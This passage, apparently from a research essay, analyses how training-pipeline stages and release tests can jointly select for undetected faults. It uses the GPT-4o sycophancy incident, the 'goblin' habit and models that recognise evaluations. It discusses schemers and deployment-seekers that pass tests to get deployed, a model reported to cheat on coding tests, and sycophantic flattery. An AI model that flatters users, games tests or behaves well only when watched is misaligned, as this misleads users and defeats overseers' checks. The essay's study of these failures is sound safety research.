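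The size of the reversal is uncertain. The peak figures come from 20 answers per problem. When Aphale and Liu tested the models after RL with 128 answers per problem, the same two checkpoints solved 59.7% and 55.3% within ten attempts, and RL had made all five checkpoints worse. There was no reversal with DeepSeek-Coder, a stronger model with 6.7 billion parameters and a success rate far above 8.3%. Its checkpoints had the same ranking on ten attempts before and after RL. A rule for choosing SFT checkpoints can thus work well with one base model and badly with another.

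### Rankings of 23 checkpoints

*No Second Run* reports a similar but weaker effect one stage earlier. The developers ranked 23 checkpoints of their 30-billion-parameter model by average score on 22 benchmarks. They then gave each checkpoint a short round of SFT and ranked the results on a different set of 13 benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.80 among the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among the 10 later ones. In the earlier group, the checkpoint from step 159,000 fell from first to third after SFT, while the one from step 210,000 rose from sixth to first.

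After SFT, the checkpoints ranked almost exactly from newest to oldest, with the latest first in both groups. In the published scores, the rank correlation between training steps and results after SFT is about 0.96. The developers ran SFT only once per checkpoint, so some of the reshuffling may be luck, but luck wouldn't sort the checkpoints by age. Training was evidently still improving the model in ways that the first set of benchmarks did not measure, and a developer who had stopped when those scores levelled off would have lost the later gains. Choosing the wrong checkpoint would have done less harm, since the initial leaders ended up only 0.6 and 1.1 points below the best checkpoints in their groups.

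Other training setups show the same mismatch. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), the researchers chose among six configurations by their results after RL, because strong results just before RL did not identify the best starting point. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that robot-control checkpoints with similar success on a first attempt can differ after RL, and that success within many attempts better predicts their performance after RL. Developers tune the optimizer to get the strongest base model, but *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* found that, in models of up to 150 million parameters, settings that made the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights gave better results after further training.

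Large differences between models tend to persist, however. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gave three base models identical SFT, and they ranked on a programming benchmark in the order that three tests of the base models had predicted. Their final scores were far apart, at 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a two-point lead after SFT persisted through RL, but only for 20 steps and with one random seed. A stage's metric can usually separate good candidates from bad ones, but is much less reliable for choosing among the best few.

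### Equal models that diverge later

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, provide better evidence of new behaviour than a lower mathematics score does. They started from one checkpoint of OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion parameters, and trained copies of it on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the number already used to train it. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. Both copies then received the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

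After SFT, the two models were within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. Lu and colleagues then trained both on the same pairs of answers, with a method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The preferences concerned helpfulness, but as a side effect, the share of harmful requests refused fell by 32.2 points in the web-text model and 24.0 in the safety-text model. The gap between the models was larger when they used RL to teach them to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 in the safety-text model.

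The order of the data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Later preference training reduced refusal by about 21 points on average when the safety text came last, compared with 36 points when it came first.

A developer who compared the candidates after SFT would have had no reason to prefer the safety text, and might have rejected it because it lowered general ability by about 0.9 points. But the loss of refusals doesn't strictly meet the definition, because preference training caused it even in the model trained on ordinary web text, and the earlier choice affected only its size. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found little difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

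The effect may not matter in large models. It shrank from 9.1 points to 3.0 when the 500 million tokens made up 0.1% of earlier training, and to about 0.5 when they made up 0.0125%. Developers who end pretraining with a much larger share of special data could still see it, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a commercial model.

### Short-sighted learners in an outer loop

In an older experiment, described in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their results by changing the data they will later receive. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better if it drives away the readers who are hard to predict. A learner that considers only its current result has no reason to do this. The experiment tested whether such learners remain short-sighted when an outer loop around training selects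 among many of them.

The outer loop was population-based training, which combines hyperparameter and checkpoint selection. Many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the algorithm replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to the hyperparameters.

In one test, each learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next one by a point. A learner that always cooperated averaged 0, while one that always defected averaged −0.5. Training was based only on the current reward, so the learners should have learned to defect, which was the intended behaviour in this test.

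Without the outer loop, the learners almost always defected. With population-based training, they often learned to cooperate, even though the outer loop also judged them by the reward from a single step. Suppose one learner in a group of cooperators switches to defecting. It gains half a point once, and selection may copy it. From then on, it scores −0.5 because of its own earlier defection, while the cooperators score 0, so selection replaces it with a copy of a cooperator. Because the current reward depends partly on past behaviour, repeated selection favours learners whose earlier choices led to higher rewards later.

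Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and this happened only when the population was large enough and the intervals between selections were short enough. A second test, in which a learner could make future predictions easier by giving a bad one now, had a similar result. Regularly moving the learners between copies of the environment mostly solved the problem, because the benefit of one learner's cooperation then went to another.

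They also built a toy news recommender with 20 learners, selected by accuracy every 10 steps. This outer selection loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Compared at equal accuracy, the loop caused more change above about 60% accuracy and less below that. Moving learners between environments did not help here.

These learners were tiny, and in the prisoner's dilemma each had a single adjustable number. The result doesn't fully meet the definition either, since adding the outer loop alone produced the behaviour. But it shows that two selection processes with nearly the same metric can favour opposite behaviour when one acts repeatedly on the consequences of earlier choices. This effect has little opportunity to develop in a pipeline with four choices and a few dozen candidates, but more in an automated loop that runs for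 hundreds of rounds, especially if the loop's data depend on what earlier models did.

### The argument for compounding

The case for expecting such behaviour in real models rests on five premises:

1. Each stage picks its winner by its own metric.
2. Those metrics leave some behaviours unmeasured.
3. Choices at different stages shift such a behaviour in the same direction, interact, or change what later training does to it.
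4. Later stages do not undo the result.
5. The final tests do not catch it.

All five conditions have to hold for the same behaviour, which is demanding, but a model has a great many behaviours, and one bad case is enough to cause a problem.

Kang and colleagues describe separate metrics as common industrial practice, though developers can avoid the problem when they have the resources to judge early candidates by later results. The second premise is hard to dispute because no set of benchmarks covers everything. Disagreement is mostly about the other three premises.

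One objection is that stages may be nearly additive. The 20 changes from Karpathy's experiment worked together, DeepSeek-Coder's checkpoints kept their ranking, and even in *Quagmires* the SFT score predicted the final result fairly well. If most interactions are small, tests of single changes will predict most of what the finished model does. This is probably true of average ability, which nearly all of these experiments measured. It is less certain for refusals, where Lu and colleagues found a large difference between models that had looked the same. And even if the stages are additive, small shifts in the same direction can together pass a threshold.

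Another objection is that later training may correct earlier mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after RL. SFT on eight corrupted solutions, which kept the form of reasoning but not its substance, led to 69.3% accuracy after RL, compared with 35.0% for RL alone. The model needed to learn the format, and RL taught it the correct reasoning.

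Other gaps have been harder to close. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) directed extra SFT data towards subjects that earlier training had neglected. None of 240 gaps between pairs of subjects met the study's 5-point standard for repair, and only 30 met another standard based on ratios. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues gave models heavy SFT after different kinds of pretraining. The model pretrained without reasoning data averaged 42.8% on mathematics, while the best model pretrained with it averaged 64.7%. They also found that high-quality pretraining data can have a benefit that appears only after SFT, so an early comparison can undervalue a good candidate as well as miss a bad one.

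These results are compatible if later training mainly corrects faults that its own metric measures and that it has enough data to fix. RL with a checker for correct answers can repair faulty reasoning because faulty reasoning loses reward. The same kind of RL removed refusals in Lu and colleagues' models, where the reward depended only on arithmetic. Later training is therefore least likely to accidentally repair a behaviour that no metric measures.

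None of these experiments trained a separate model for each change, trained another through the complete pipeline, and found a behaviour that appeared only in the finished model. There is good evidence for the separate steps, particularly that a stage's winner can be a poor starting point for the next stage, but the full chain is still an inference.

The last objection is that a final test may catch a bad combination. In the example with A and B, any test of the damaged quality would show a 2-point drop, however well each change had done alone, so a developer who ran such a test would not need to have predicted the interaction. Finding the cause is harder, since ten changes leave 45 pairs to examine, and Kang and colleagues note that a poor result after RL could come from the RL itself or from the SFT before it. But if honesty fell while the benchmark score rose, the model would pass a final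 test that repeated the benchmark.

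## Two documented cases: flattery and goblins

OpenAI has published accounts of two faults produced by its training pipeline. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. From late 2025, several successive models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI did not publish the single-change models that the definition requires for either case, but it released much more extensive measurements of the goblin habit than of the flattery.

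### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update often included many small changes to training. Staff tested each change separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it for launch. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. OpenAI set the weight of each signal.

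The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

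Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how the company chose which version of its model to release. Their account comes from a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers created many versions with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. One version, which employees called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

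The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI trusted the A/B results over the testers' unease. Its offline evaluations looked good, and it had no release test for sycophancy.

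The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

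The system prompt was an early suspected cause. Willison (2025) compared the original prompt, which instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", with its replacement, which instructed it to avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the new prompt was only a stopgap and that the line about vibes was not the cause, which leaves training as the remaining explanation.

### Metrics that rewarded agreement

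At least four signals could favour an agreeable answer: the thumbs reward in training, and the A/B test's measures of thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. All four can rise when people enjoy an answer, whether or not it is right. Because the two stages shared this bias, the A/B test was poorly suited to catching a fault that the new reward might have caused, and could even make the fault look like an improvement.

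A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would only have reduced the role of luck, and many users seem to have really liked the model. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 100,000 people may still have been using it every day, according to Fortune (2026), and some protested that its successor was cold.

The final choice among versions probably contributed less to the flattery than training did. If OpenAI compared five finalists and the A/B score correlated with sycophancy at 0.3, picking the winner would have raised sycophancy by only 0.35 standard deviations, whereas reinforcement learning can raise it much more.

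How strongly people prefer agreement depends on who is asked and about what. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three public datasets of human preferences and calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which came from annotators in five countries. Much of this preference was harmless, since people often preferred agreement with valid claims.

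For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, a more worrying result than the averages show. The Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings probably resemble the Arena votes more closely, because both come from ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. A reward based on thumbs ratings could therefore look only mildly biased overall and still favour flattery where users most need correction.

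### One strong reward or several weak ones

OpenAI's explanation suggests, but does not establish, that sycophancy was a behaviour no single stage would have chosen. The definition requires that neither the default model nor any model with only one of the changes be sycophantic. OpenAI said the changes "looked beneficial individually", but it had no release test for sycophancy, so a change that caused sycophancy on its own could have looked beneficial too.

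A calculation shows what is at stake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training on a reward changes a model's tendency to agree with false claims. Suppose the model initially agrees with a share $p$ of them, and agreeing answers earn $\Delta$ more reward than correcting ones. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn the same reward and so do all correcting ones, their formula for the optimally trained model gives a new share $p'$ with

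$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\beta\Delta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. Now take $p$ = 20% and $\beta$ = 5. Let the primary reward penalise agreement with false claims by 1 point, and let three new signals each favour it by 0.4 points.

| Reward signals | $\Delta$ | False claims the trained model agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | −1.0 | 0.2% |
| Primary and one new signal | −0.6 | 1.2% |
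| Primary and two new signals | −0.2 | 8.4% |
| Primary and all three | +0.2 | 40% |

All three single-change models look nearly as sound as the default, but the finished model agrees with 40% of false claims. This meets the definition if the threshold is, for example, 10%. The effects on the reward add up until they outweigh the penalty, so no unusual interaction is needed.

Suppose the thumbs reward alone favours agreement by 1.2 points and the other two changes have no effect. The finished model again agrees with 40% of false claims, but so does a model trained with only the thumbs reward, so this case doesn't meet the definition. Nobody could tell these two histories apart by examining the finished model.

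OpenAI's evidence doesn't distinguish between them either. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and has published no ablation, an experiment that retrains the model without one of the changes to measure that change's effect. Its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out the day after the rollback began and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that the teams examining HH found one cause, the excessive weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. This change alone could even have weakened the primary reward, since any new signal takes some influence from the existing ones.

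One reward may therefore have caused most of the effect. That wouldn't quite settle the question, because the other changes could still have been necessary. If the thumbs reward contributed 0.9 of the 1.2 points in the example, a model with that change alone would agree with 13% of false claims instead of 40%. Whether the update then met the definition would depend on the threshold.

Another problem with the threshold is that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, called GG, which was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. If GG is the default and the threshold is below GG's level of flattery, the April update's flattery cannot count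 as a new behaviour.

### What would settle the question

If the update had consisted of only the three changes that OpenAI named, the experiment would need five models: GG, three versions of GG with one change each, and HH. The same sycophancy test, with a threshold set in advance, would apply to all five. It would have to run with and without user memory, since memory might matter only when the model has something to remember. Each further change in the update would require another model.

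OpenAI may already have most of these models, because it tested the adjustments independently before combining them. If so, it could score them for sycophancy without new training. Scoring one more model, HH without the thumbs reward, would show whether the flattery depended on that reward.

Researchers outside OpenAI have studied similar pressures, though not in GPT-4o's training. Besides the preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined AI judges as a source of reward. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with judges instructed to emphasise either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 10 steps, models trained with judges that emphasised the value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained with judges that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points (39.9% against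 36.9%). They chose the 20 values in this test because they expected them to have this effect. For 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions.

Memory had a larger effect. Placing a one-paragraph user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in the incident. This makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible and means a sycophancy test without user profiles could miss part of the problem. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the three pressures separately and never trained a model under all of them, so their results provide little evidence about the combined effect.

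Saved checkpoints could help date the change. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. They inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. In most lineages, models already gave way to users before post-training began. In one version of Olmo 3, the user's opinion raised the chance of abandoning the verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points only 2,000 steps into the next stage, which introduced instruction data. Post-training then raised the average effect in some lineages and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 points.

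Changing the data can therefore shift this behaviour a great deal before any reward is involved, which is a reason not to dismiss the "fresher data" in OpenAI's list. Average scores can also hide differences between models. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base by different routes gave in on different questions, even when their averages were similar.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during a reinforcement learning run. Such measurements from the April run might show how much each reward contributed to the flattery.

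### The goblins

The second fault was much easier to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed at first, but after GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and many of the mentions came from conversations with users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language.

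Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average non-Nerdy response.

The prompt explained some of this. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same problems during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin", and did so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with creature words scoring higher in 16. If creature words were equally likely to score higher or lower in each dataset, they would score higher in at least 16 of 21 only 1.3% of the time.

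OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as goblins became more common with that prompt during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increase without the prompt was presumably much smaller, because goblins were so rare there. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

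Reused data could then reinforce the habit. During reinforcement learning, the model writes some answers that mention goblins, and developers use such answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The next model imitates them and mentions goblins more often, and its answers can enter the data for the model after that. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

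OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant.

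The original habit doesn't meet the definition, because one reward favoured it and a model with that reward as its only change would very probably have shown it, with or without the Nerdy prompt. In this incident, a behaviour spread from the setting where a reward favoured it to settings where no reward applied, and probably from one model to the next.

GPT-5.5 is a less clear case. The habit could have come from the fine-tuning data, from the Nerdy reward in its own training, or from both, and OpenAI does not say whether its training included that reward. Comparing four versions of the model, one for each combination of including or omitting the creature examples and the reward, would separate these causes. The increase would count as a behaviour that no single stage would have selected only if it required both the examples and the reward.

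### Goblins in open models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the habit in two small open models to study how it spreads. They fine-tuned copies to mention goblins under one system prompt, then measured how often the copies mentioned them under other prompts. A Llama model trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. When the training prompt instead described a playful mentor, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under others.

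That is some evidence against easy transfer from a personality like Nerdy, but these models learned by imitation, while OpenAI's learned from a reward. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model learned to cheat on coding tests under a "programmer" prompt. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and 53.6% under one that explicitly prohibited cheating.

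They also found that earlier training affects how far a later habit spreads. When a model first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, then learned it again under a specific prompt, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Much of that drop is unsurprising, because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins without a system prompt.

Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then used a specific prompt to teach it to praise users for their solutions to mathematics problems. They measured sycophancy by how often the model confirmed wrong solutions. In a model without the goblin training, the rate was 20.7 points higher under the training prompt than under others. Goblin training reduced this gap to 7.4 points, so the sycophancy had spread more evenly across prompts.

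The size of this effect varied between pairs of behaviours, and nobody has shown it in a commercial model. It is still a controlled example of one training stage changing the effect of the next, even though the first stage taught only a harmless verbal habit. Whether it would meet the definition depends on the threshold, since some of the sycophancy spread without any goblins.

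## Whether release tests filter out bad models or select for undetected ones

A release test is a final selection step, and it can only choose among the models that earlier stages produced. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott gave the example of a developer with a list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, meaning one that behaves as intended even when nobody is checking. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass.

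Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 give aligned models, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 give misaligned models, and 90 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has an even chance of being aligned:

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.1}=50\%.$$

Aligned models in the example are nine times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so each pass multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 9. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 1 to 1 after one test, 9 to 1 after two and 81 to 1 after three, which is a 98.8% probability of alignment. The extra tests also add fairly few failed training runs. The developer needs about 6 runs on average to get a model through one test, and about 14 to get one through all three.

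All of this assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that the 90 misaligned models that pass the first test would pass any other test too, perhaps because they can tell when they are being tested. If each aligned model also gets the same result on every test, the second and third tests change nothing, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 50%. If aligned models fail each test independently, each extra test lowers that chance slightly. Two tests leave 81 aligned models and 90 misaligned ones, so the chance drops to 47%.

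| Tests passed | Unrelated errors | 1% of misaligned models pass every test | One blind spot common to all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 88% | 50% |

The middle column is the main concern. It assumes that only one misaligned model in a hundred can pass every test and that the rest pass each test independently. Even so, the chance that a model passing them all is aligned stays below 89%, however many tests the developer adds. Because AI judges often share errors, a developer who uses them for several release tests should not rely on the first column.

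### Repeated attempts

MacDermott's developer throws away an idea when its model fails and moves on to another. Suppose the pipeline instead trains each idea up to ten times, with different random seeds or slightly different settings, and keeps the first model that passes. Whether the model is aligned depends on the idea, but each attempt has its own independent chance of passing. An aligned idea is then almost certain to pass at some point. A misaligned idea passes at least once with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is

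$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.65}\approx 15\%.$$

With 50 attempts per idea it is barely above the original 10%.

A developer who counts the failures can recover most of the information that retries hide. A failure divides the odds of alignment by 9, just as a pass multiplies them by 9. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned, one that passes on the second has 10%, and one that passes on the third has about 1%. The 15% figure averages over all of these cases and is right only for someone who sees the pass but not the earlier attempts.

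Real retries are rarely independent. Ten checkpoints from one training run are nearly identical, and if they all behave alike on the test, testing ten gives the same result as testing one, so the chance stays at 50%. With these numbers, the chance for most pipelines is probably between 15% and 50%.

Switching to a new idea doesn't fully solve the problem either. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that the ideas on a developer's list have much in common because they come from the same community and rely on similar data and methods. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. Trying a new idea is then no different from retrying an old one, and if an idea passes within ten tries, the chance that it works is again about 15%. Every failed test should lower the developer's confidence in the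 whole list.

### Testing a model and training it to pass

MacDermott mainly contrasts using a test to reject models with using it in training. He assumes that a small change to the weights would let any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while remaining misaligned. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, training will probably find that change. Nearly every misaligned model then passes, and the chance of alignment goes back to 10%. Rejecting finished models doesn't change them, so a pass remains informative.

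He compares this to looking for a French speaker. Stopping passers-by and asking them to translate a sentence will mostly find people who speak French, but putting up a poster that offers a large prize for the translation will mostly attract people who looked it up.

MacDermott acknowledges that the argument about training is an intuition, because nobody can be sure which way the penalty would move the weights. He also acknowledges that real developers don't draw ideas at random. They use earlier results to decide what to try next, which is adaptive reuse, and they usually want the highest score they can get. He still thinks this is much closer to random trial than to training on the test. That seems fair for hyperparameter searches, where Fregonara and colleagues found little harm, but much less fair for a search like Gallego's, where the code could check which test it was running.

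The reply accepts the arithmetic but disputes the general rule. The odds that a model is aligned after passing a test are the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test may reduce this multiplier but raise the prior odds. Even if the training makes every model pass, and so makes the test useless, the developer does better than MacDermott's 50% if it also makes more than half of the ideas work. If the training raises the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 30%, 25% of ideas would have to work for the developer to break even.

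Neither side offers experimental evidence on whether training on a test could raise the share of aligned models that far. The reply suggests that this is more plausible early in training, before a model is capable enough to get around the test. Cost is also a constraint, because a developer who can afford only one or two large runs can't reject five models out of six and may end up releasing one that failed.

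Another objection is that 10% and 90% are too generous. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. MacDermott concedes this. He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only stop or train against the detector, and his example shows a third option. He adds that several decent, independent detectors could replace one very good one. With these numbers, a model would have to pass seven tests before its chance of being aligned exceeded 50%, and it is hard to believe that anyone could design seven tests whose errors are unrelated.

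### Models that act to be deployed

In the example, all misaligned models are equally likely to pass. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider which kinds would pass more often. They attribute a model's behaviour to "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern when the behaviour it causes earns reward. They call a pattern a motivation if it steers the model toward actions predicted to lead to some result. They use the word to predict behaviour and make no claim about what the model experiences.

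Models with several kinds of motivation could earn the highest reward in training. A *reward-seeker* wants the reward itself. A *deployment-seeker* (also called an influence-seeker) aims to be the model that the developer ends up using. A *schemer* wants to be deployed to help it pursue a long-term goal. A model with a collection of narrow habits, each suited to one type of task, could do equally well. A model with the motivation that the developer intended may do slightly worse, because a flawed reward sometimes favors the wrong behavior, such as satisfying a faulty test case.

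Before releasing a model, developers examine it using evidence they kept out of training, and if they dislike what they find, they change something and try again. One possible check is an "honest test", in which the developer credibly offers the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker accepts, even if it can predict that the developer will then refuse to deploy it, while a deployment-seeker or a schemer declines to avoid being caught.

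Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pool of 100 candidate models contains 50 that behave as intended, 45 reward-seekers and 5 deployment-seekers. Each test passes 90% of those that behave as intended, 10% of the reward-seekers and all of the deployment-seekers.

| | Before testing | After one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave as intended | 50 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Reward-seekers | 45 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
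| Deployment-seekers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Share that behave as intended | 50% | 83% | 88% |
| Deployment-seekers as a share of the bad models | 10% | 53% | 92% |

The tests both filter out bad models and select for undetected ones. A random model that has passed both tests is much safer than one that has passed neither, but if it is bad, it is almost certainly of a kind the tests can't detect. Testing never increases the number of deployment-seekers, but it does increase their share of the pool, and stricter tests increase it more. If only 1% of candidates pass, a type that always passes can go from 0.1% of the candidates to 10% of the models that could be released.

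The number itself can rise if the developer responds to failures by changing the training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up, argues that this is the more likely way for problems to arise. If a developer notices reward-seeking and adjusts the training until the signs disappear, the result may be a model that hides them. Keeping the tests out of training isn't enough to prevent this, because other changes to training can also make a model better at recognising or gaming tests. A developer whose training keeps producing visibly misaligned models can release one anyway, train harder against the warning signs or fall behind competitors. Redwood Research expects competition to make the first two options tempting.

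This is an argument about idealised types, and neither post tests it. Mallen and Shlegeris say their model mostly repackages existing ideas, and they list several reasons why it could mislead. Current models are far from earning the highest possible reward, and much of their behaviour still comes from pretraining. Many probably never discover the reward-earning tricks that selection would favour. A schemer that can't reliably tell a test from real use may give itself away. Early learning can also determine what a model later tries, in which case the order of training matters more than which motivation would eventually earn the most reward.

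Readers of the post raised further doubts. The post mentions that schemers might be likely because so many long-term goals would lead to scheming, and one reader objected that this count means nothing unless we know which goals neural networks tend to learn. Another expected the first dangerous models to be far from optimal, so their starting tendencies would matter more than selection. The same reader noted that companies now shape a model's character largely through written descriptions of how it should behave, which the selection model doesn't represent well. A comment on *Physics of RL* concedes another omission, which is that some motivations may win because they improve their reward faster than others. These points weaken the case for expecting deployment-seekers in particular. They matter less for the table, which applies to any fault the tests miss, including a mundane one like the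 goblins.

### Models that recognise tests

The most plausible blind spot shared by many tests is that models can recognise them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. This effect has been observed in real models, but why they behave differently is disputed.

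In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that such models may be trying to give researchers what they seem to want, rather than hiding goals of their own. Even when told they were in ordinary use, the models they asked judged 15% to 55% of conversations to be evaluations. Text written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues argue that concealment is a poor explanation if a model believes it is being tested and misbehaves anyway. They admit that a clever schemer might distrust clues about whether it is being tested and act differently, and they couldn't separate sycophancy from scheming by measuring one model's internal activity.

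A model that behaves better when it detects a test can pass several release tests for that same bad reason. Whether it wants approval or deployment matters less than this pattern. According to Baek and colleagues, the opposite error is also possible: a fairly harmless model can act badly because the researchers seem to want a dramatic result. Together, these errors would lower the 90% in MacDermott's example and raise the 10%.

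In one study, fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of evaluation. This suggests that earlier stages could weaken a later test. If a reward or a user-preference score favours agreeable models, it could incidentally favour models that are better at recognising tests. Nobody has traced this effect through a real pipeline.

### A simulated population of models

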